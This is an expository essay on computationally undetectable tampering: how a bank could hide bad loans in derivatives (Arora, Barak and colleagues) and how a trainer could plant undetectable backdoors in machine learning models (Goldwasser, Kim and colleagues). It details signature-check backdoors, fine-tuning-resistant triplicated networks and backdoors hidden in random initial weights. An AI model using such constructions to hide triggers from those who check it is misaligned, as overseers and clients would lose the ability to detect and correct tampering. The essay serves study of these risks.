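# Computationally undetectable tampering in financial derivatives and machine learning models, and what it means for checking long AI outputs

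## What it means for tampering to be hidden by computation

Tampering is computationally undetectable when its traces are in plain view but no feasible amount of computation would reveal them. The idea comes from cryptography, where a good cipher turns a message into something that an eavesdropper cannot tell from random noise. Researchers have since applied it to products that buyers must take partly on trust. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2010) argued that a bank could load some of the securities it sells with bad loans, in a pattern that no buyer could feasibly find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company training a model for a client can likewise hide in it a way to control its output. Both results rest on unproven assumptions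 about which problems are computationally hard. AI systems now produce work too long for a person to check line by line, and whoever accepts it is in a position somewhat like the buyer's, though how similar is debatable.

### Making and undoing

Multiplying 7019 by 5683 takes a minute with pencil and paper and gives 39888977. Recovering those two numbers from the product takes longer. Someone dividing it by one prime after another will try about 750 of them before reaching 5683. A computer does that instantly, but the gap between multiplying and factoring widens as the numbers grow. In 2020 a French and American team factored a 250-digit number, the product of two 125-digit primes. UC San Diego estimated that this took the equivalent of 2,700 years of work on one powerful computer core. Anyone can confirm the answer in a moment by multiplying the two factors announced by LORIA, a French computing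 laboratory. The numbers used to protect real communications are more than twice as long.

Sellers can exploit this asymmetry. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on the value of something else, usually a price, though Stulz's *Should We Fear Derivatives?* mentions contracts that depend on the temperature at John F. Kennedy airport. In a 2011 article for *Communications of the ACM*, Arora and colleagues describe a derivative that no buyer could price. The contract contains a 10,000-digit integer and pays if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the integer's factors. The seller made the integer by multiplying two primes, so he knows which digits pay and can price the contract as well as he can forecast unemployment. The buyer can read the whole contract but cannot work out the factors.

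In this example, a buyer could put bounds on the price, because large primes end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A variant from the slides of a talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, gives the buyer less information. The seller pays $1 million if the Dow Jones index a year from now matches the first five digits of a factor. Nobody trades either contract, and neither is an example of undetectable tampering, which requires that the buyer cannot tell whether anything is hidden. Here the buyer knows that factors exist, because a quick test shows that 39888977 is not prime without producing either factor.

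### Efficient computation and the guessing game

Computer scientists call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, when its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps on an input of size 100. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰ on the same input, or about forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. Factoring seems to lie between the two. Arora and colleagues give the time for an n-digit number as roughly exp(n^(1/3)), and nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

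The definition describes how quickly a problem gets harder as it gets larger, which does not settle how hard a problem of a given size is. Keith Irwin raised this objection in the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) about its 2010 result. He pointed out that exponential time can still be short enough to be practical for the securities that banks actually sell, and the 2010 paper had not worked out the time for any of them. Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the paper, conceded the point about real securities and replied that real-world complications should only make pricing harder. That is plausible, but it does not fully meet the objection, because a small enough problem is still easy however fast difficulty grows with size.

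Cryptographers make "cannot tell" precise with a guessing game. There are two sources of objects, A and B. A hidden coin flip picks one of them, the source produces an object, and a tester examines it and names a source. Blind guessing wins half the time. The tester's advantage measures how far it does better:

advantage = | Pr[tester answers "B" on an object from A] − Pr[tester answers "B" on an object from B] |

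A tester that answers "B" on 53 percent of B's objects and on 50 percent of A's has an advantage of 0.03, and it wins 51.5 percent of rounds. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every power of n, it is smaller than one divided by that power once n is large enough. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives 1/2ⁿ as an example of a negligible advantage and 1/n¹⁰ as one that is not negligible. The definition excludes 1/n¹⁰ because a tester with that advantage could, given fresh objects, play a polynomial number of rounds and combine the evidence until it was nearly sure.

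Arora and colleagues use a looser standard for finance in their fuller 2012 working paper. Two kinds of portfolio count as indistinguishable within a margin ε if every efficient buyer's estimates of their expected yields differ, on average, by less than ε.

Both standards compare sources of objects rather than single objects, because for any single object there is a short program with the right answer written into it. For example, a program that just prints "7019" factors 39888977 at once. So a claim of undetectable tampering needs an honest distribution, meaning the range of objects that an untampered process would produce. For Arora and colleagues, the honest process is a bank assigning its loans to pools at random, and for Goldwasser and colleagues it is a particular training algorithm. Anyone who rejects the chosen honest process has no reason to accept the claim that tampering is undetectable.

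The advantage of a tester with unlimited time is limited only by the statistical distance between A and B, also called total variation distance. This distance is half the sum, over all possible objects, of the absolute difference between the object's probability under A and its probability under B. The lecture slides *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010) explain that no tester can have a larger advantage than this, because the best strategy is to name, for each object, whichever source is more likely to produce it.

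A tester with unlimited time may be able to tell two sources apart even when no efficient tester can. Suppose source A prints 200 random bits, and source B stretches 100 random bits to 200 using a fixed algorithm. B can print at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so a tester with unlimited time could list them all, check whether a given string is on the list, and almost never be wrong. Cryptographers nonetheless believe that for some algorithms, no efficient tester can tell B's output from A's.

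Both founding results hide tampering only from parties with limited computing power. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of bad loans and would catch the dishonest bank. Statistical hiding is stronger because it also works against unlimited testers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) achieves it for certain networks. The tampered and honest models are so close in statistical distance that even an unlimited tester who can see every number in the model has at most a small, stated advantage over guessing which is which. The proof still relies on limits on computing to show that outsiders can't find for themselves the inputs that the dishonest trainer can produce at will.

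### Random instances and planted structure

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient method fails on some of its inputs. Factoring may be hard in this sense even though half of all integers are even and so have an obvious factor. Worst-case hardness is not much use to a cheat, who needs the instances he produces to be hard. He needs average-case hardness, which means that typical random instances are hard.

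Average-case hardness is a stronger assumption than worst-case hardness. The conjecture P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve, concerns only worst cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists it as still open. The CITP post explained the financial result by saying that the buyer's problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Barak corrected the emphasis in the comments, writing that the paper assumes average-case hardness, which is stronger than P ≠ NP but, if true, covers exactly the instances that arise in the paper. For a few problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), cryptographers have proved that random instances are hard if a related problem is hard in the worst case.

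The usual way to hide a secret in a random instance is to plant a structure in it. Suppose a coin flip decides, for each pair among 1,000 people, whether the two know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone will typically have about 15 members. Now suppose a planter secretly picks 25 people and introduces them all to one another, which adds about 150 acquaintances to some 250,000. Chance would practically never produce such a group of 25, so anyone who finds it can be almost certain it was planted. But there are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ groups of 25 to look through, while the planter only has to keep a list of names. Cleverer searches exist, and with 1,000 people they would succeed on an ordinary computer. The conjecture is that no search stays efficient as the crowd grows if the planted group is well below the square root of the crowd's size.

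A bank can plant a pattern of this kind in the table that assigns loans to securities. In machine learning, the natural place to plant one is in the randomness used at the start of training. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest unit of a neural network, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A network joins many of these units in layers. A training algorithm draws the starting weights at random (the random initialization), then adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a set of labeled examples, such as past loan applications and whether the borrowers repaid.

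Training starts from a random draw, so two runs on the same examples end with different weights. A training algorithm therefore produces a distribution of models, which is the honest distribution in the guessing game. Some methods never adjust part of the draw. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, the first layer is a grid of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it stays fixed throughout training. In Goldwasser and colleagues' method for hiding tampering even from a client who can read all the weights, the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and interferes only with the random draw.

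### Lemons, pools and tranches

The financial proof also draws on George Akerlof's 1970 description of a market in which sellers know more than buyers. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, one car in five is a worthless "lemon", and only the sellers know which. A buyer who can't tell the cars apart will pay $800. Owners of working cars who want more than that withdraw, so the share of lemons rises, and the market can shut down. Trade survives if owners of good cars need cash badly enough to accept $200 less than their cars are worth to a buyer. Economists call that gap a wedge.

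Pooling reduces it. In *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary that accompanied the 2011 article, a seller has 100 such cars and sells the right to use up to 80 of them. The commentary calls it "highly likely" that at least 80 will work, but the chance is only about 56 percent. Still, any shortfall is usually small. The buyer can expect a little over 78 working cars on average, so the commentary's price of about $80,000 is roughly right.

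Banks do the same with debt. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a security that draws its payments from a pool of loans or other debts. The bank cuts those payments into slices, called tranches. The senior tranche has first claim on the money, and the junior tranche takes the first losses. In the 2011 article the pool holds 100 mortgages, each of which yields $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The senior tranche has a claim on the first $80 million, so it loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. The buyer does not know whether the default rate is 10 or 15 percent, and the bank does. If defaults are independent of one another, which the article itself calls "a big if", the binomial formula gives the odds:

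| Default rate | Expected yield of the whole pool | Chance that the senior tranche pays in full | Expected yield of the senior tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | 99.9% | about $80.0 million |
| 15% | $85 million | 93.4% | about $79.85 million |

Arora and colleagues mistakenly give 99.9 percent for the 15 percent case as well. Their talk used the same pool with a $70 million threshold, which does make the chance of full payment at 15 percent defaults higher than 99.9 percent. With the article's threshold, the risk of some loss rises from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15, a large change for a buyer who wanted something as safe as a government bond. The economic argument still holds because it depends on the average. Not knowing the default rate makes the value of the whole pool uncertain by $5 million, but the value of the senior tranche by only about $150,000.

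The choice of threshold can also reveal to buyers what the bank knows, as Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005. A bank that knows its default rate is 15 percent sells the whole pool for $85 million, the price that the most pessimistic buyer would pay. A bank whose rate is 10 percent would lose $5 million on that sale, so it sells the senior tranche for close to $80 million and keeps the junior one. Buyers treat the kept tranche as evidence of quality. The bank with the worse mortgages could do the same and gain about $150,000 on the senior tranche, but it would be left with a junior tranche worth about $5.15 million when it would rather have cash. If keeping that tranche costs the bank more than about 3 percent of its value, copying does not pay. In DeMarzo's model the wedge shrinks toward zero as the number of loans grows. But his bank sells a single pool and can adjust only the threshold, while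 a bank that sells thousands of CDOs also decides which mortgage goes into which pool.

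## The proof that a seller can hide bad assets in a portfolio of derivatives

### One pool

*The Pooling and Tranching of Securities* (DeMarzo, 2005) works out how much of a pool of loans a bank has to keep to convince buyers that the loans are good. The bank privately knows that the loans will pay x on average. It prefers cash now, so it values a dollar of future payments at δ dollars, where δ is below 1, while buyers value it at the full dollar. If the bank sells a fraction q of the pool, and buyers price the whole pool at P(q), it gains q(P(q) − δx).

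The worse the assets, the more he gains from each extra share he sells. Buyers therefore take a large sale as bad news and pay less per share. For the price to match the true value at every quality, it has to fall by (1 − δ) percent for each extra percent on offer. A seller with the worst possible assets, worth x₀, has nothing to signal and sells everything. These conditions fix the schedule:

share sold = (x₀ / x)^(1/(1−δ))

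Suppose δ is 0.9 and the assets are worth 12.5 percent more than the worst case. The seller can get their true value only if he sells at most 31 percent of them, and he loses 10 percent of the value of the rest.

Pooling alone hurts a seller who knows each asset's quality. If he sells the assets one at a time, he can keep most of the good ones and sell all of the bad ones, whereas a pool forces him to offer the same share of everything. DeMarzo proved that pooling can help him if he also tranches the pool. If the risks that even the seller cannot foresee are independent from loan to loan, they average out in a large pool, and he can issue a senior tranche with a face value close to x₀. That tranche is nearly riskless, so its price hardly depends on what he knows, and he can sell all of it. The lemon cost on the tranche goes to zero as the pool grows. The seller still has to keep whatever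 the pool is worth above x₀, which costs him (1 − δ)(x − x₀). If the unforeseeable risks all move together, they do not average out, and pooling does not help him.

### Many pools, drawn as a graph

Arora and colleagues keep the seller who prefers cash but assume he has too many loans for one pool. If he could put them all into one pool, their model would reduce to DeMarzo's.

The seller holds N classes of assets, such as mortgages made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores, and each class contains C loans. In a good class, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, and in a lemon class every loan defaults. Buyers know this, and they know that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2n. Only the seller knows the actual number and which classes are lemons. He packages the loans into M derivatives, each with D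 loans from D different classes, and every buyer can see which loans each derivative contains.

Suppose a seller has 10,000 classes of 100 loans each and packages these million loans into 2,500 derivatives of 400 loans. Of the 10,000 classes, 200 are lemons, the maximum when n is 100. Each good loan pays $1 if it does not default. The simplest derivative in the paper is a binary CDO, which pays a fixed sum if few enough of its loans default and nothing otherwise. Here it pays $170 if at most 230 of its 400 loans default. The seller can always cover that, because 230 defaults leave 170 loans that pay, and he keeps any surplus.

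The portfolio can be drawn as a bipartite graph, which has two sets of dots and lines only between the sets. Here, one set is the 2,500 derivatives, the other is the 10,000 classes, and a line joins each derivative to every class from which it holds a loan. An honest seller draws the million lines at random, but a dishonest one secretly picks m derivatives and draws far more lines from them to the lemon classes than chance would produce. The chosen derivatives and the lemon classes then form a dense subgraph, a set of dots with unusually many lines among them. The seller has planted this subgraph, much as the planter in the earlier example introduced 25 people to one another. Arora and colleagues call the chosen derivatives a booby trap.

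The seller also gives the other derivatives slightly fewer lemons than they would get by chance, so that the lemon classes appear about as often overall as the good ones. Every derivative still has D lines. A buyer therefore can't detect the tampering by counting the lines at each dot.

### Why about √D lemons are enough

The seller does not need to fill a pool with lemons. Out of 400 good loans, an average of 200 default, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 10. The limit of 230 is three standard deviations above the average. Replacing a good loan with a lemon turns half an expected default into a certain one, so 60 lemons raise the average to 230 and 120 lemons raise it to 260. The usual bell-curve approximation gives the chance that the derivative fails:

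| Lemons among the 400 loans | Expected defaults | Chance of more than 230 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.13% |
| 8 | 204 | 0.43% |
| 40 | 220 | 15% |
| 60 | 230 | 50% |
| 80 | 240 | 87% |
| 120 | 260 | over 99.9% |

In general the standard deviation is √D/2. If the limit is three standard deviations above the average, 6√D lemons make failure almost certain. That is 30 percent of a pool of 400, but 6 percent of a pool of 10,000 and 0.6 percent of a pool of a million. The 2011 article, *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, compares this to an election with n voters in which about √n vote together and the rest choose at random. The group that votes together has a good chance of deciding the result.

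The table also shows why the seller concentrates his lemons. The first few in a derivative barely change its odds of failing, the next several dozen raise them greatly, and any beyond about 100 add little. Arora and colleagues show that he does best by giving each derivative either no lemons or some fixed multiple of √D. In the example, about 80 lemons per derivative cause the most failures per lemon. The proof uses 6√D, or 120.

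The 200 lemon classes contain 20,000 loans. If the seller shuffles honestly, each derivative gets about 8 lemons, and about 12 of the 2,500 derivatives fail, compared with 3 if there were no lemons. The extra failures cost buyers about $1,400. If he instead puts 120 lemons into each of 166 derivatives, almost all of those fail, and buyers lose about $28,000. Of that, $10,000 is what good loans would have paid in place of the lemons. The other $18,000 comes from the good loans in the failed derivatives. On average, 140 loans in each of those pools still pay, and the seller keeps the money because the derivative pays nothing.

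### What a buyer can check

A buyer with unlimited computing power can detect the tampering without knowing which classes are lemons. He can go through every possible set of 200 classes, count how many classes from the set each derivative holds, and refuse the portfolio if he finds a set from which many derivatives hold more classes than expected. In the example there are about 10⁴²⁴ sets to try.

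This test is fair to an honest seller, because a trap practically never arises by accident. Theorem 2 of the paper proves this by comparing the number of places a trap could be, meaning ways to choose the lemon classes and the overloaded derivatives, with the chance that random lines would make a trap in any given place. In the example there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰ places, and the chance at each is below one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. The 2009 draft of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* points out that the absence of a trap then acts as a signal, like the share that DeMarzo's seller keeps. A buyer who has confirmed that there is no trap knows that the lemons are spread thinly and can do little harm.

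An efficient buyer can't run this test, and Arora and colleagues assume that no other efficient test works either. Under their densest subgraph assumption, no efficient method can tell a random graph from one with a planted trap if the trap is small enough. There must be well over √N lemon classes and well over √M trapped derivatives. The number of extra lemons in each trapped derivative, d, must be only around √D, and md²/n must stay well below D√(M/N). When d is close to √D, the seller can trap up to roughly n√(M/N) derivatives. These limits are based on what the best methods known at the time could not detect, so they may not hold against better methods.

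The proof assumes that buyers cannot distinguish the two kinds of graph. This assumption is close to the conclusion. It applies directly to the graphs that a dishonest seller would produce, and no proof derives it from a better-known problem. It almost immediately implies that traps stay hidden. The theorems also show how much money a trap can cost buyers while remaining small enough to hide. Theorem 1, for example, takes the assumption as given and lists the resulting costs.

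Anyone with a spreadsheet could detect the $28,000 trap, because two of its derivatives would have about 80 classes in common, while two honest ones have about 16. The example shows how the damage works. The theorems describe what happens as portfolios grow and the lemons spread over many more classes, so that such overlaps no longer stand out from random variation.

Even an honest seller cannot simply publish a proof that his portfolio is clean, because computer scientists believe there is no simple way to prove that a graph lacks a dense subgraph. He would have to earn trust in some other way or use a kind of derivative that is harder to rig.

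### Lemon cost and the cost of complexity

Arora and colleagues measure the damage with a portfolio's lemon cost, which is its expected payoff with no lemon classes minus its expected payoff when there are 2n lemon classes and the seller has placed them as badly as possible for the buyer. A seller without any lemons would have to accept this discount if buyers feared the worst.

Let R be the honest source of portfolios, and let P be any source that efficient buyers cannot distinguish from R. The cost of complexity is the largest possible gap between the average lemon cost under P and under R. The lemon-free payoff is the same for both and cancels out, so the gap is the difference between their average payoffs when there are 2n lemon classes.

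These estimates for binary CDOs ignore constants and logarithms, and scale the payments so that all the loans in one class together pay about 1. Each derivative is then worth about N/M. A random graph is not perfectly even, and in the worst case for the buyer, the lemon classes are concentrated in about n/√D derivatives. Multiplying by N/M gives a lemon cost of nN/(M√D). With a hidden trap, n√(M/N) derivatives fail, so the lemon cost is n√(N/M). Without any derivatives, it is n.

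Theorems 3 to 6 cover this case and three others. A tranched CDO is the ordinary kind, whose senior tranche loses only the amount by which defaults exceed the limit. A CDO-squared is a CDO whose pool consists of other CDOs. The last two columns give the costs when N is 10,000, M is 2,500 and D is 400:

| Product | Lemon cost without a trap | Lemon cost with a trap | Example, no trap | Example, trap |
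|---|---|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | n | n | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | nN/(M√D) | n√(N/M) | 0.2n | 2n |
| Tranched CDOs | nN/(MD) | n√(N/(MD)) | 0.01n | 0.1n |
| Binary CDO-squared | near 0 | N/4 | near 0 | 2,500 |
| Tranched CDO-squared | near 0 | n√(N/(MD)) | near 0 | 0.1n |

A buyer with unlimited computing power can hold the seller to the costs without a trap, but a buyer limited to efficient computation has to allow for the costs with one. The last two columns evaluate formulas that leave out constants and assume a limit on defaults that rises slightly faster than three standard deviations as the pools grow. The values are useful for comparing products, but they do not predict what would happen with a portfolio that small. The expression for tranched CDO-squared follows the paper's summary table and the proof of Theorem 6, because the theorem's statement gives n√(M/N), which the proof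 does not support.

Binary CDOs support the paper's claim that derivatives can make the lemons problem worse than selling the loans directly would. This happens when the number of classes is between M and M√D. Below M, the trapped portfolio costs less than n, while above M√D even an untampered portfolio costs more than n.

The claim does not extend to tranched CDOs, at least on these figures. When a trapped derivative in the worked example has 260 defaults, its senior tranche loses about $30 of its $170, whereas a binary CDO would lose everything. Each default costs the tranches at most the one payment the loan would have made, so the total lemon cost cannot exceed n. In the table, a trap raises that cost tenfold, from 0.01n to 0.1n, but buyers are still better off than if they had bought the loans directly. So the abstract's statement that derivatives can "amplify the costs of asymmetric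 information" depends on the derivatives being binary.

Arora and colleagues defend the binary kind as realistic. Even a small loss on a supposedly safe security can lead to a rating downgrade, a sharp fall in price and lawsuits, so a holder's real losses may jump when the limit is passed. This argument is reasonable for some holders, such as those who have to sell after a downgrade, but weaker for a buyer who can hold the tranche until it matures and collect whatever it pays.

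With a CDO-squared, the same lemons can cost the buyer far more. In the binary version, a single outer derivative on all the binary CDOs pays N/4 unless the number of CDOs that fail reaches a limit. The seller sets that limit halfway between the number of failures expected from an honest portfolio and the number expected from a trapped one. In the worked example those numbers are about 12 and 170, so the limit is about 90, which a trapped portfolio almost always reaches and an honest one practically never does. Lemons that cost a holder of the plain loans $10,000 would then cost the buyer of the outer derivative $250,000, half of what all the loans would be worth without any lemons. With tranching the loss is much smaller, because it again grows in proportion to the excess. The cost of the lemons in a trapped portfolio is the same as for ordinary tranched CDOs, while their cost in an honest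 portfolio falls almost to zero.

### What sellers lose when buyers expect a trap

These costs are what buyers could lose if they pay the price of an honest portfolio. Buyers who understand the problem will not pay that price. As David Parkes put it in the commentary *Complex Financial Products*, either sellers fool buyers and make excess profits, or buyers learn not to trust sellers.

 In the second case the cost falls on honest sellers, and Arora and colleagues estimate it by returning to DeMarzo's signalling model.

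Their Theorem 7 restates his result for a seller who offers a fixed security. If buyers think the security could be worth anything from f₀ to f₁, and it is actually worth f, the seller can sell a share of (f₀/f)^(1/(1−δ)). Theorem 8 applies the same formula to a whole portfolio of CDOs, valuing it at the least it could pay out for a given number of lemon classes. Computing power matters because it determines f₀. A buyer who cannot rule out a trap must include the trapped portfolio in the range of possible values, which lowers f₀.

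In the paper's example δ is 0.9, a tenth of the classes are lemons and buyers fear that a fifth might be. A good class is worth $1, so the seller's loans are worth 0.9N in total and the worst case is 0.8N. The seller's loss is the gap between what he gains here and what he would gain if buyers knew everything he knows:

| What the seller offers | Worst value buyers allow for (f₀) | Value used in the formula (f) | Share sold | Seller's loss, as a share of N |
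|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, without derivatives | 0.80N | 0.90N | 31% | 6.23% |
| One ideal tranched CDO | 0.80N | 0.80N | 100% | about 1% |
| Many CDOs, buyers with unlimited computing | 0.75N | 0.76N | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many CDOs, efficient buyers | 0.60N | 0.80N | 6% | 8.54% |

A seller who sold nothing would lose 9 percent, so buyers' fear of hidden bad assets almost stops trading. That fear also leaves the seller worse off than if he had offered the plain loans.

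The last two rows are only illustrations, because Arora and colleagues chose the ranges of value and did not derive them from particular portfolio sizes. Their percentages are also correct only if f is at the top of the range, which is the value of a portfolio without lemons, but this seller has n lemon classes. With f in the middle of the range, the losses are about 1.9 and 7.5 percent. The order of the four cases stays the same, and derivatives are still a worse choice than plain loans when buyers are efficient.

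The estimate also depends on the Symmetry Assumption, which is that all the CDOs have the same structure and the seller keeps the same fraction of each. Without this assumption, the seller might signal more cleverly, for instance by keeping a larger share of the CDOs he knows to be clean. Arora and colleagues find the assumption plausible because buyers cannot tell the CDOs apart. They conjecture, but do not prove, that treating all the CDOs alike is the seller's best strategy.

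They test the conjecture on two simple alternatives. In one, the seller puts all his lemons into a separate portfolio and gives it away. This raises the highest possible value of the rest, but his gain depends on the lowest possible value, which does not change, so he does best to give away nothing. In the other, he splits the CDOs into two equal portfolios and can offer to keep a different fraction of each, but he does best to keep the same fraction of both.

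DeMarzo's own results give reasons both to doubt the assumption and to accept it. His seller does better with separate sales than with a plain pool because he can vary the share he keeps, which is a reason for doubt. But that proof requires the worst possible pool to be as bad as all the worst possible assets put together. He notes that this can fail when investors know how many accounts are bad but only the issuer knows which, as with credit card debt, and that pooling may then help even an informed seller. The CDO buyers are in a similar position, since they know that there are at most 2n lemon classes. Not every CDO can be trapped, but any one might be, so buyers could price each as if it were trapped if the seller offered them separately. If a better way to signal exists, the 8.54 percent is too high. The lemon costs in Theorems 1 to 6 would not change, because they do not depend on how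 the seller signals.

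## The 2022 proofs that a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model

Goldwasser and colleagues show how a trainer can cheat a client in a similar way, using the example of a bank that pays an outside company, which they name Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs "approve" or "refuse". Snoogle delivers a classifier that works well on ordinary applications, but keeps a secret method for altering any application slightly, perhaps only in the last few bits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service.

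### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

The definition uses three algorithms. Train is the honest training method, which takes labeled examples and returns a classifier h that maps every input to +1 or −1. Backdoor is the dishonest replacement, which returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that

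distance(x, x′) ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The altered, or "triggered", input must stay within a small distance γ of the original, and the classifier must give it the opposite answer. Goldwasser and colleagues measure distance by the number of changed entries and by straight-line length. They also define a version for models that output a number between −1 and +1, where the key holder chooses whether to push the output toward −1 or +1.

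The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish classifiers produced by Backdoor from those produced by Train, whatever the data. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box tester receives the whole model, including its weights.

Snoogle also has a commercial worry that customers could learn to clean new applications themselves by comparing their originals with the cleaned versions. With a non-replicable backdoor, such comparisons do not help. The formal definition compares two people who both have the full model, one of whom can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as he likes. Each tries to produce a pair of nearby inputs with different outputs, and the one with extra access may not reuse a triggered input he received. The backdoor is non-replicable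 if that access improves his chances at most negligibly.

The definition has to be comparative because most models already have adversarial examples, which are inputs where a small change leads the model to a wrong answer even though nobody planted a backdoor. An outsider may find some of these without help.

### Why the bank's own tests do not help

The bank will probably test the classifier on past applications that Snoogle has never seen. This measures accuracy well, but it cannot reveal an undetectable backdoor, because such a backdoor evades every efficient test, including this one. If tampered classifiers scored noticeably lower than honest ones, the bank could use the score to tell them apart. So tampered classifiers have to be just as accurate, and triggered inputs have to be extremely rare among ordinary ones.

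A toy construction in the 2022 paper illustrates how rare the inputs that trigger a backdoor can be. Snoogle picks a random secret string of n bits and builds a network that overrides its normal answer only when an input passes n yes-or-no checks, one for each bit. Any given application passes all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 128, a bank that tries a billion applications has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of hitting one that passes. Someone who knows the string can make any application pass by changing at most n of its entries. The construction fails if the bank can read the weights, because the string is in the network. Enough cleaned applications would also reveal the string.

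### A backdoor for any model

Goldwasser and colleagues fix the second problem by replacing the secret string with a digital signature, the tool that software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer keeps a signing key private and publishes a verification key. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature, but producing one requires the signing key, even for someone who has seen signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be.

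Snoogle can take a classifier h from any training method and add a signature check that runs alongside it. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature:

h̃(x) = the answer that the message requests, if the signature is valid; h(x) otherwise

The signing key is the backdoor key. If one-way functions exist, every training method provably has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable.

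The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out, so the classifiers appear identical to an efficient black-box tester. Reading the weights does not help anyone find such an input, because the weights contain the verification key but not the signing key.

Non-replicability also follows from the difficulty of forging signatures. If someone who has seen many cleaned applications produces a new pair of nearby inputs with different outputs, the pair cannot contain a new valid signature, so the difference must come from a flaw that was already in h. He could have found that flaw without seeing any of Snoogle's cleaned applications, by generating his own signing and verification keys, putting his verification key into the model in place of Snoogle's, and making as many cleaned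 applications as he wanted.

A bank that reads the weights may notice the signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network is enough to check a lattice-based signature. Such a network would look more like the product of ordinary training, but they do not prove that this hides the check. A bank that found the check could also use it against Snoogle by rejecting every application that carries a valid signature. Common signatures are several hundred bits long. They would fit easily in a photograph but not in the last digits of a loan amount, so the bank example illustrates the idea well but fits the theorem poorly.

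### Persistence under further training

A client who cannot find a backdoor might hope to remove it by training the model a little further. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

Most versions of the signature check persist through further training without extra effort. On every input the client can produce, the check fails and adds nothing to the output. Small changes to its weights therefore don't affect the error, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

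By the persistence theorem, for any network N with yes-or-no outputs, there is a network N′ that gives the same output on every input and does not change under gradient descent, whatever measure of error the client uses. N′ contains three copies of N and outputs the majority answer, so it is about three times the size of N and has one more layer. Changing a single weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on the effect of changing that weight alone, and that effect is always zero.

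This protection is easy to spot. A client who reads the weights will see three identical copies, and a client who tries further training will see that the weights don't change. Either client could then delete two of the copies or change many weights at once by some other method. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors described below can be made persistent.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

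To hide a backdoor from a bank that can read every weight, Snoogle needs a particular training method. Goldwasser and colleagues use random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Each unit has a list of weights gᵢ, which are random draws from a bell curve, and a random offset bᵢ. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ:

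answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Snoogle changes only how it draws the weights gᵢ. It picks a secret list of numbers, the key, and then draws weights for which gᵢ·key is almost exactly a whole number plus a half.

To trigger the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input. If the sum inside one unit's inner brackets is 0.1, the unit outputs cos(36°), or 0.81. If adding the key raises that sum by 3.5, the unit outputs −0.81 instead. Every unit's output changes sign in this way, so the total changes sign and the answer flips, whatever output weights training produced. The proof assumes that the original total is not extremely close to zero, because the key raises each sum by only approximately a whole number plus a half.

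The tampered weights cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, a pattern cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". A bank that knew the direction would notice the layers immediately. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that telling pancakes from ordinary Gaussian samples without knowing the direction is hard, provided that certain worst-case problems about short vectors in lattices are hard even for quantum computers.

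The undetectability theorem is proved by reduction. If the bank had an efficient test for tampered networks, anyone could use it to find out whether a batch of weights from an unknown source consisted of pancakes. They would put the weights in the first layer, train the output weights as usual and run the bank's test on the result. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient method can tell whether the weights are pancakes, so the bank's test cannot exist. The argument covers every efficient test, including those not yet invented, and it holds even if the bank sees the training data and the random numbers as well as the finished network. Even a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data would not help, unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

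This backdoor is easy to copy. A customer who subtracts his original application from the cleaned one has the key and can use it on any other application, so Snoogle could not expect to sell the service many times.

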